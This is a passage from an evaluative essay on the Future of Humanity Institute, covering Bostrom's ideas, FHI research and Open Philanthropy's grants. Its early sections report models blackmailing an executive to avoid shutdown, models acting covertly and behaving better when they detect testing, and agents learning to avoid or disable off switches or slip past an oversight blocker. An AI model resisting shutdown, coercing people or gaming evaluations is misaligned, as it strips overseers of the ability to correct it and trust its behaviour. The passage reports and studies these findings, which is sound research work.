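These differences partly support Goertzel's complaint that Bostrom's fears applied to only one kind of design. Language models also understand ordinary morality fairly well, as Davis expected of a machine that had read everything. But experiments on recent models give some support to Bostrom's point that a machine can understand a rule without caring about it.

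In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model managing email at a fictional company found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other ways out, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But some models stated in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway. This behavior is close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence, although the models are very unlike the machines he described.

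OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, reported a related problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may have come from that recognition. Bostrom had predicted this difficulty in his account of the treacherous turn, though recognising a test requires much less of a model than hiding a plan for years.

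It is too early to judge whether Superintelligence was right about takeoff speed. The takeoff it describes starts only at about human level, so the gradual progress of recent years, which people sometimes cite against the book, is compatible with it. Bostrom predicted the dangerous behaviours of AI systems more accurately than their design. For the donors, this means that some of the early safety research, such as attempts to specify a perfect goal in mathematics, probably applied to systems that nobody has built.

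### Bostrom's later view of timing

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, but his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) surprised some of his readers. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that went well might cure ageing, so anyone who died during a delay would miss the chance of a cure.

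His simplest model asks whether an immediate launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

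(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to delay the launch while safety research makes it less dangerous, since launching now and never launching are not the only realistic options. In most of his scenarios the best delay is a few months or a few years. He separates the time before general AI is ready from a deliberate pause just afterwards, when researchers can study the real system. He expects safety work to go fastest early in that pause, so he favors reaching general AI quickly and then slowing down before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

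If this is right, OpenAI seems to have done less harm by speeding up AI than by increasing competition. Reaching the stage just before launch a year early would do little harm and might even save lives. But a company with three rivals close behind it will find it hard to pause for a year before launch, and that pause reduces the danger more than any other part of the plan.

Bostrom also trusts testing more than he did in 2014. In his new model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 80% of the time. A machine capable of a treacherous turn would pass them all. He does not claim that real tests would be this reliable, but the model leaves out the danger he had made famous. He also treats a medical breakthrough without superintelligence mainly as a variation on the model, although he grants that one could make much longer waits worthwhile.

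*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper, does not retract the book, because it counts only people who exist now. *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who might live in the future. In a preface to a forum version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse that view too but dropped it because the text was getting too long. For a reader who counts future people, his 2003 argument about astronomical waste still applies, and the deaths during a short delay to make AI safer are hardly a reason against it.

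### A break-even calculation

The book's effect on the risk of catastrophe can be written as

net change in risk = (chance the book was decisive × months OpenAI gained × added risk per month) − risk removed by earlier safety work

"Decisive" means that OpenAI would not have existed without the book. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by 12 months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Suppose also that the book started serious safety research 18 months earlier, and each year of head start reduces the risk by 0.2 points. The earlier research then reduces the risk by 0.3 points, which offsets three of the 12 months of acceleration.

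| Chance the book was decisive | Expected acceleration | Added risk (points) | Risk removed (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 25% | 3.0 months | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 0.36 | 0.30 | +0.06 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

On these figures, the book did more good than harm only if the chance that it was decisive was below one in four. If half of the early safety research concerned the wrong kind of AI, the risk removed falls to 0.15 points and the threshold falls to one in eight.

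Bostrom's argument about delay makes acceleration look less harmful. At 170,000 deaths a day, about five million people die in a month, or 0.06% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and if only existing people count, then the net harm from a month of acceleration is equivalent to about 0.04 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1. The book could then have brought AI forward by nearly eight months before it did net harm. For anyone who gives much weight to future generations, the limit is still three months.

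A 10% or 20% chance that the book was decisive, as in the upper rows of the table, is easier to defend than 50%. Musk was afraid of AI before he read Bostrom, Google owned DeepMind before the book came out, and Altman gave Google's lead as his reason to act. On these numbers, a small net benefit is therefore more likely than net harm. But if OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by two years instead of one, the 20% row becomes a net harm.

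## 2015 to 2021: research on AI safety, forecasting and pandemics

*Superintelligence* made research at FHI much easier to fund. By Sandberg's count, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, which Musk mostly funded. That total probably includes the $1.5 million for the joint centre with Cambridge. The technology investor Alexander Tamas also supported FHI's work on AI safety.

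The European Research Council, the EU's main funder of academic research, gave €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution. FHI was to look for something better than the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should avoid an action until they know it is safe) for cases where nobody can estimate the danger well. The award is better evidence of FHI's academic standing than Musk's money is, because the Council relies on panels of academics with no particular ties to effective altruism.

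### Machines that accept interruption

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied what such a program learns when people keep stopping it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 a turn on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch.

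Orseau and Armstrong's remedy has two parts. The off switch overrides the robot's actions without changing the task, so the robot's records look as if it had decided to go inside. The robot must then learn in a way that ignores the actions people forced on it. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on exactly this point. Each scores an action by adding the reward r to a discounted value of what comes next, where γ is a number below 1:

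Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Q-learning scores an action as if the robot will act as well as it can afterwards, even when a person is about to interrupt it, so interruptions don't lower the score. Sarsa includes the forced action in its score, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action it would have chosen itself. They proved a weaker version of this result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

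The proofs require the switch to fail sometimes, though less and less often, because an agent that people always stop in some situation never learns what it should do there. On the schedule for the idealised agent, about 7% of presses would still do nothing after a million steps, although the operator could press again. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had already given the agent the right reward, which Bostrom considered one of the hardest parts of the control problem.

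Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Armstrong had been working on the problem since 2010 and might have continued there without FHI, but probably with less time for it. In 2017 DeepMind researchers included the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. They noted that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without changes. Developers now use methods of that family to train language models, which can also learn about off switches from text before anyone has pressed one. Researchers today mostly use experiments to look for resistance to shutdown, as Anthropic did in its blackmail tests.

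### The price of a human overseer

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether a program could learn a task without making a single disastrous mistake. They used three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic move. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

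With no oversight, the players caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50. Punishing a player for catastrophes without blocking them worked less well, because the Pong player kept forgetting to avoid them and had to cause another to relearn.

Road Runner was harder because the player could score more by dying and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the player learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not detect this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

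Saunders and colleagues were frank that their method would not scale. They estimated the human labour as

time = seconds per judgement × frames watched per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed as examples

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. If the player had already been fairly safe, attempting a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, the same training would have taken 110 days, because a person has to watch a safer program for longer to collect enough mistakes.

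The Future of Life Institute and FHI paid for *Trial without Error*, and one of its four researchers was at Stanford. Bar Hilleli and Ran El-Yaniv had published a similar scheme in 2016. A month before *Trial without Error*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, described the method that became reinforcement learning from human feedback. It does not require a person to watch every move, and it became the preferred method for language models. Supervision is still an open problem in robotics, where most systems need an operator to decide when to step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). *UniIntervene++* gives that decision to another learning program while a person stands by. FHI's experiment was a clear early measurement of the difficulty, but the field would have encountered it anyway.

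### Drexler's services and a test of truthfulness

Eric Drexler, also at the institute, challenged Bostrom's view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected very capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or designing a component. Together these services could automate AI research, so AI could improve quickly without any single machine that had goals of its own. He based this on how engineers and companies already work, since a customer usually wants a particular job done within a fixed budget.

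Sandberg thinks Drexler's report anticipated much of what happened with language models. Companies did first sell them mainly as assistants that answered one request at a time. But customers also want to hand over whole projects, so companies have since built systems that plan and act for hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists the software that turns models into agents as one of four drivers of progress. Drexler therefore described the AI of 2023 better than that of 2026. Karnofsky had already suggested that AI could be a tool instead of an agent, but it is hard to think of another university that would have employed an engineer to develop the idea at such length.

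TruthfulQA (2021) was much closer to the needs of AI companies. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of FHI and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wrote 817 questions on topics where misconceptions are common, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at reproducing popular falsehoods. The researchers had tested many of the questions on GPT-3 and kept those it got wrong, which partly explains its poor score.

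Ough reported in 2024 that major developers were still using the test. Since then it has become mostly of historical interest, because newer models have been trained for years to avoid such errors and may have seen the questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, instead uses short factual questions that are hard to get right and checks whether a model admits ignorance. OpenAI had its own reasons to measure truthfulness in 2021, so a similar test would probably have appeared within a year or two even without this one.

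### Asking AI researchers about the future

FHI's early surveys had an obvious weakness in who answered them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast that machines had an even chance of reaching a high level of intelligence by 2040–2050. Only 29 of its 170 respondents were among the most cited researchers in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, whose participants were more likely than most to think AGI achievable.

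For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues instead wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, and respondents differed only slightly from people who had not replied in the seniority, citations, gender and country comparisons.

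Together, the respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Another group, asked when machines could do every job, answered 122 years. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the 77-year gap comes from the wording. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Respondents also thought their own profession would be among the last that machines could replace. Depending on the region, they expected a machine to be able to replace an AI researcher in 80 to 124 years, and a surgeon in 31 to 46.

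The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority, and 12% wanted less. These answers suggest that many experts thought superintelligence was distant but still wanted someone to prepare for it, although Etzioni had argued that experts did not share Bostrom's worry.

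Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey with mostly the same questions.

| Round | Replies | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines able to do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A separate 2019 round, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060. The forecast hardly moved for six years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) then reported a fall of 13 years between two rounds little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out between those rounds. The 2023 round also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, as AI Impacts notes, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change.

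A forecast that can move so far in a year is not much use for planning. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that even the headline dates depend on how the analyst fits curves to people's answers and combines them. Where forecasts can be checked, researchers have tended to underestimate the speed of progress. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and it could do so about three years early. Todd finds that over the past 18 months AI experts again underestimated progress, though by less than the general public and people with strong records in political forecasting.

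Sandberg accepts that there is good reason to doubt the forecasts, but thinks the attitudes of people in the field are worth knowing in themselves, which is probably the better defence of the surveys. A newer survey, which Sandle (2026) covers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

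Sandberg also says that FHI pioneered such surveys, which is only partly right. Seth Baum and two colleagues published one in 2011, the same year as FHI's first. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a nearly identical question in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and got a median of 2061 from AI experts. The 2016 survey was also partly the work of Yale and AI Impacts. AI Impacts already existed, although Ough describes the survey as its start. Without FHI there would still have been a similar estimate in 2017, but there might not have been a series of surveys with the same wording, which made the shift in 2023 visible.

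### COVID-19 and biosecurity

FHI had studied engineered pandemics for years before COVID-19. Early in 2020, its biosecurity team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which advised officials from several governments and had 10,000 users a day. A grant to expand the project fell through for administrative reasons.

The most important scientific result came from Jan Brauner and colleagues, who published *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* in *Science* (2021). They collected the dates on which 41 countries introduced various restrictions between January and May 2020. They then used a statistical model of daily cases and deaths to estimate how fast the virus had been spreading and how much the spread fell after each measure. Countries had introduced the measures in different combinations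 and orders, so the researchers could separate most of their effects.

| Measure | Estimated cut in transmission | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Closing most non-essential face-to-face businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

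By these estimates, a government that had already taken the other steps gained fairly little by ordering everyone to stay at home. But the uncertainty intervals are wide, and most countries closed schools and universities at about the same time, so the model could not separate the effects of the two. Several of the same researchers later studied Europe's second wave and found smaller effects, especially for closing schools, probably because schools had become safer. Governments that applied the first estimates unchanged in 2021 would have overestimated the benefit of closing schools.

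This was a collaboration among many universities, including Imperial College London, Harvard and Cambridge. A different team at Imperial had published estimates for 11 European countries in June 2020, and researchers in Vienna ranked measures from 79 territories that November, a month before Brauner's paper appeared online. So governments would have had estimates without FHI, which added a careful second opinion. Sandberg writes that the paper became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of *Science*. That can't be true of citations by other scientists, since the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands. He may be thinking of mentions in the press and on social media.

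The biosecurity team aimed most of its other work at policymakers. Its members spoke at meetings on the UN's Biological Weapons Convention and worked with law enforcement and amateur biologists. In 2019 they applied Bostrom's idea of information hazards, one of FHI's early concepts, to biotechnology. They and American experts proposed better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Gregory Lewis of FHI and David Manheim compiled cases from 1975 to 2016 in which people exposed themselves or others to dangerous pathogens. Established biosecurity centres in the United States could have done much of this work, but few concentrated on the worst possible pandemics.

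### *The Precipice* and its readers in government

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers, came out in March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. He could base his estimates for natural risks on humanity's long record of survival, but the other figures are his own judgement and didn't come from a model.

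The European project on precaution covered the same years and a similar subject, so its money probably supported Ord's book too. A similar book might have come from Cambridge, where Martin Rees was still writing about catastrophic risk for general readers, but Ord's drew on a decade of discussion at FHI.

In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly to urge other countries to act on climate change. Ord considered climate change about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The quotation shows little more than that somebody in Downing Street knew the book.

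Ord and other FHI staff also helped write *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Ord proposed that the government appoint a chief risk officer, and in 2022 it announced a head of resilience, a rather similar post. This is the clearest example of a government decision that FHI may have changed, but ministers had just been through a pandemic and had plenty of other reasons to reorganise. Eight FHI researchers were invited to speak to Parliament, and several junior ones worked temporarily inside government, where they may have had more influence than speeches show.

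Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and wrote a section of the 2020 *Human Development Report*. The Secretary-General's 2021 plan, *Our Common Agenda*, proposed an envoy for future generations and regular reports on global risks, and in 2024 member states adopted a non-binding declaration on future generations. Ord would have welcomed these steps, but he was one of many advisers, and nobody has identified a proposal that would have been left out without him.

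## 2017 to 2021: Open Philanthropy's grants and the money left unspent

From 2017 FHI's growth depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which lists eight grants to the institute totaling about $20.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with long-term risks, had given nearly $250,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
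|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 (£88,922) | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 (£1,620,452) | General support, mainly reserves |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 committed | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral positions |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 (£1,298,023) | Future research scholars |
| April 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers |
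| August 2021 | $30,000 | A survey of economists on future growth |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration and operations |

The 2018 package made up 60% of the total. The three later grants for students and scholars came to $5.6 million, more than a quarter. Most of that was for the Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at FHI. The only grant specifically for administration was 2% of the total.

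The list omits two grants for offices. *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*, Longterm Wiki's copy of an entry in the funder's database, records $776,271 in February 2020. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records another £1.5 million in December 2022. FHI shared the space with several other organisations, so only part of this money should count towards FHI's cost.

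### The reasons for the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the fullest explanation of any of these grants. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year, mostly from irregular, unpredictable academic grants. It planned to hold £1 million of the new money unspent in its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer somebody a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants.

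Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk at that point. One of the main benefits he hoped for was more work from Bostrom. He also valued the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's researchers, and their agreement with effective altruism's values. FHI worked with DeepMind on technical safety and could use new money immediately. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI.

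Open Philanthropy had several reservations about FHI. Junior researchers worked without much supervision. FHI had little experience of policy work, and its limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology might hurt its credibility or cause it to miss important points. The most serious doubt was about Bostrom. He produced a substantial share of FHI's best work, but his own work already had funding and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. The effect of extra money might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget would produce much less than double the results.

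Open Philanthropy was thus worried about a low marginal return before it gave FHI most of its money. That worry is also hard to reconcile with the hope of getting more work from Bostrom, because if his research already had funding, a further grant could help him only indirectly, for example by sparing him some fundraising.

Sixteen months later Open Philanthropy promised FHI up to eight times as much. Its public description of that award, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, does not return to these doubts or answer the questions Open Philanthropy had planned to follow up, such as what FHI's new staff had produced and whether the larger reserves had been useful. For the doctoral grant in 2020, *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* refers readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and adds that a committee set the amount by combining its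 members' judgements. Most of the public reasoning for $20 million in grants is therefore in the explanation of a $2 million grant.

The 2018 plan may still have partly addressed the doubts. Cotton-Barratt was to run the training programme, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe was already running the work on AI governance. New recruits who worked for them would depend less on Bostrom's attention. Open Philanthropy had also been pleased to see recent hires with backgrounds in machine learning.

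FHI could hire people only through Oxford, but none of Open Philanthropy's published reservations concerned the university or the possibility that it and FHI would fall out.

### The investigator's earlier job

Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to his *About Me* page. He investigated both the 2017 grant and the 2018 package, and neither write-up mentions that he used to work there. FHI's staff reviewed both write-ups before publication.

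Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked on the estimate of natural extinction risk, also moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. He spent five years at FHI and became its director of research. He later led the funder's biosecurity programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. Beckstead also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that received the $400,000 for FHI's administration. The Centre for Effective Altruism's undated profile, *Nick Beckstead*, shows that he held that seat while working for Open Philanthropy, but not whether he had any part in the grant.

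Hits-based giving allowed for such ties. They helped because Beckstead knew FHI's weaknesses from the inside and could list them better than most outsiders could have. But they also created a risk that he would overrate his former colleagues and the movement they shared. An outside reviewer would probably not have counted agreement with effective altruism as a strength.

The European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, were also supporting FHI in 2017. An independent opinion would have been most valuable on whether FHI could use £13 million well, but neither funder had reason to consider that question.

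It is odder that Beckstead, a former FHI employee, left Oxford off the list of risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager when Beckstead worked there, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", as Ough reports. Beckstead may not have noticed the problem as a researcher, or he may have known about it and thought that publishing it would worsen relations with the Faculty.

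### What Open Philanthropy promised in 2018

Oxford announced the donation in October 2018 and called it the largest in the Faculty's history. In the Oxford Martin School's announcement, Bostrom compared humanity's technology to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the money "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

The announcement put the donation at up to £13.3 million, while Open Philanthropy now lists a maximum of £13,428,434. An earlier version of the same text, on Good Ventures' website, lists £13,328,434, so Open Philanthropy must have raised the maximum by £100,000. The earlier version dates from September 2019 or soon after, and the only later amendments were in December 2020 and January 2021. Open Philanthropy was therefore still adding a little money when the hiring freeze was beginning or already in force.

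Oxford received less than the maximum. A large grant goes through several stages, and figures for this one are available only for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Promised, if all the hiring succeeded | Up to £13.43m |
| Committed at the start | £6m |
| Committed by September 2019 | $12.07m |
| Committed by January 2021 | $12.25m |
| Paid to Oxford | Unknown |
| Spent by FHI | Unknown |

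Oxford called the £6 million an "up-front commitment", meaning that Open Philanthropy had bound itself to give the money without waiting for new appointments, though it may not yet have paid it. The Future of Humanity Institute used the same phrase and described the rest as "contingent on hiring".

At first this arrangement seems to have worked. In little more than a year Open Philanthropy's commitments rose well beyond the first £6 million, presumably because FHI was recruiting. They then grew by only $184,000 between September 2019 and January 2021. The final total of $12.25 million was worth between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. This left roughly £3.4 million to £4.4 million, or between a quarter and a third of the maximum, uncommitted at the last amendment. The separate grants for students and scholars in 2020 may have replaced some of it.

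Because the later money depended on hiring, the funder could keep it if FHI failed to recruit. But this also made FHI's income depend on decisions that neither FHI nor the funder controlled. In its *Oxford Donor Charter*, the University of Oxford reserves the right to nominate candidates and manage the selection for academic posts that donors support, which it presents as a matter of academic freedom. A slow Faculty could therefore delay the money as well as the appointments.

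Sandberg remembers the funding from these years as "generous and unrestricted". That is fair compared with the EU project on human enhancement, but Open Philanthropy had named the subjects and said the largest sums would go to the training programme, biosecurity and AI governance. The money was also meant to pay for up to eight doctoral students. FHI was much freer to choose what its staff studied than to decide how to spend the money if it could not hire them.

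### How much remained unspent

Sandberg writes that "a large part of this grant would remain unspent". He blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, later, its hiring freezes. He gives no figure, and his phrase could mean either that Open Philanthropy kept money it had promised but never committed, or that Oxford held money FHI could not use.

The difference matters because he appears to be counting from the full £13.3 million. The table below assumes that £9.5 million was committed, which is the middle of the likely range, and uses the current maximum of £13.43 million. The shares in the first column are only examples.

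| Share of the maximum unspent | Total unspent | Never committed | Committed but unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £4.0m | £3.9m | £0.1m |
| 50% | £6.7m | £3.9m | £2.8m |
| 70% | £9.4m | £3.9m | £5.5m |

Most people would call 30% of a grant a large part of it. In that case, almost all of the unspent money would have stayed with Open Philanthropy rather than going to Oxford.

The only larger figure comes from an anonymous comment in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, which said that FHI had "at least" about £10 million in the bank in 2020. The commenter cited the report's sentence about the unspent grant, but that sentence doesn't give a bank balance. The 2018 package could hardly have produced that much by itself, because Oxford would have had to receive everything Open Philanthropy had committed, and FHI would have had to spend almost none of it in two years of rapid growth. FHI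 also had reserves and the two grants from 2020, so a total near £10 million is possible, but nothing in the report supports it.

FHI's staff contracts allow a rough estimate of how much money a hiring freeze could leave unspent. Sandberg explains that FHI used contracts of two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and that it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of staff. An institute with that turnover has to recruit constantly to stay the same size. Suppose it has 40 staff on three-year contracts that end at an even rate, and it keeps 30% of them. About nine people leave each year, and under a freeze nobody replaces them. Over three years the institute loses 42 person-years of work. At the £75,000 per person-year that Amlin's agreement paid, about £3.2 million would go unspent.

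The real sum could easily have been larger, because salaries had risen since Amlin's agreement, FHI had planned to grow, and the governance team left Oxford in 2021. It could also have been smaller, because other funders paid for some of the posts. But £10 million would have employed all 40 people for more than three years, so a freeze that let existing staff finish their contracts would have taken a long time to save that much.

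It is also unknown where the unspent money went. Sandberg does not say, and Open Philanthropy's page on the package, last amended more than three years before FHI closed, records no refund. Oxford may have returned the money, moved it to related research with the funder's agreement, or kept it. Oxford's general policy is to put gifts into the part of a university trust fund whose purpose is closest to the donor's. If that policy covered this donation, the Faculty could not simply have spent the remainder on unrelated teaching. But a grant with hiring conditions may well have had its own terms. A list of the payments Oxford received and FHI's balance on the day it closed would answer the question.

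### Whether unspent money is a loss

Open Philanthropy could use any uncommitted money it kept, and any of the rest it got back, to fund other work on the same risks, perhaps with better results. The freeze may even have kept it from making some poor grants. It had predicted that additional money for FHI would achieve less and less, and the last few million pounds were the most likely to disappoint.

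Leaving money unspent still has drawbacks. The money cannot help anyone else while it sits in a university account, and delay is a serious problem for donors who believe that the most dangerous technologies may be only years away. A grantmaker may also hold back money for a promise it expects to keep. Other donors may read about a gift of £13.3 million and conclude that the institute needs nothing from them. That could be useful if they give to a poorer organisation instead, but it leaves the institute more dependent on its main funder.

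How much the delay mattered depends on what else Open Philanthropy could have funded. One of its reasons for the 2017 grant was that FHI was "shovel-ready", able to start work on AI risk at once, which suggests that such opportunities were scarce. If Open Philanthropy had more money than good places to give it, leaving a few million unspent kept very little else from being funded. The larger loss was the research that the people FHI didn't hire would have done there. Some of them presumably did similar work elsewhere, so that loss is also smaller than the number of unfilled positions suggests.

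An assessment of FHI's value for money should therefore leave out the unspent part of the $20.4 million, because including it would make the institute look like worse value than it was. It should still count what was lost through the delay, since the failure to use the money was one of the main things that went wrong.

### The scholars grant of 2021

The $3.1 million for early-career researchers is the hardest of the eight grants to defend, because a shortage of money was not FHI's immediate problem. By April 2021 the hiring freeze had been in force for several months, and the Research Scholars Programme had tried and failed to recruit a new group in January. The 2018 package was already supporting the programme, and in May 2020 Open Philanthropy had also given £1.3 million to hire future scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*.

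There were some good reasons to go ahead. The 2018 money covered the programme's costs only until 2021, so without a new grant FHI might have had no funded places to offer if the freeze had ended. Many universities had restricted hiring during the pandemic, and it was reasonable to expect these restrictions to be temporary. A funder's promise might also have strengthened FHI's case for an exception. FHI still looked strong, with about as much influence in government as it would ever have, and Cotton-Barratt did not resign until August.

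Whether the grant was a mistake depends mostly on whether Open Philanthropy could get the money back. Suppose that, if hiring resumed, the grant would do 30% more good than the best alternative use of the same money. If hiring did not resume and Oxford returned the money after two years, the delay would cost 10% of its value. With p as the chance that hiring resumes, the grant is worth making when

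0.3 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above 25%. If Oxford never returned the money and it did no good there, the 0.1 becomes 1 and p has to be above 77%.

In the spring of 2021, a 25% chance was easy to believe, and the Faculty did later allow some exceptions. A 77% chance would have been much harder to justify three months after a failed recruitment round. A promise conditional on permission to hire, as in 2018, was therefore a sensible bet, but an unconditional payment would have been a mistake even given what people knew at the time.

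Open Philanthropy describes the money as two years of support, given through the University of Oxford. The Faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising as well as its hiring, so either it made an exception for this grant or Oxford did not accept the money. A year later the programme still had no new scholars.

Open Philanthropy gave the $400,000 for administration by a different route, through Effective Ventures, a charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021, about a year after the freeze began. It suited FHI's difficulties better than another research grant would have. Carrick Flynn, a former FHI administrator, recalls in the discussion of Sandberg's report that he once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university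 had approved it.

But a charity could not make appointments at Oxford, no matter how well it paid its administrators. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI, left in June 2022. Ough reports that the institute had no more staff by then than when she arrived in 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's first major grant.

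## 2017 to 2026: the Governance of AI programme and GovAI

FHI's largest team left Oxford before Tanya Singh resigned. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started the team in 2017 as the Governance of AI Program. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and an independent non-profit in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

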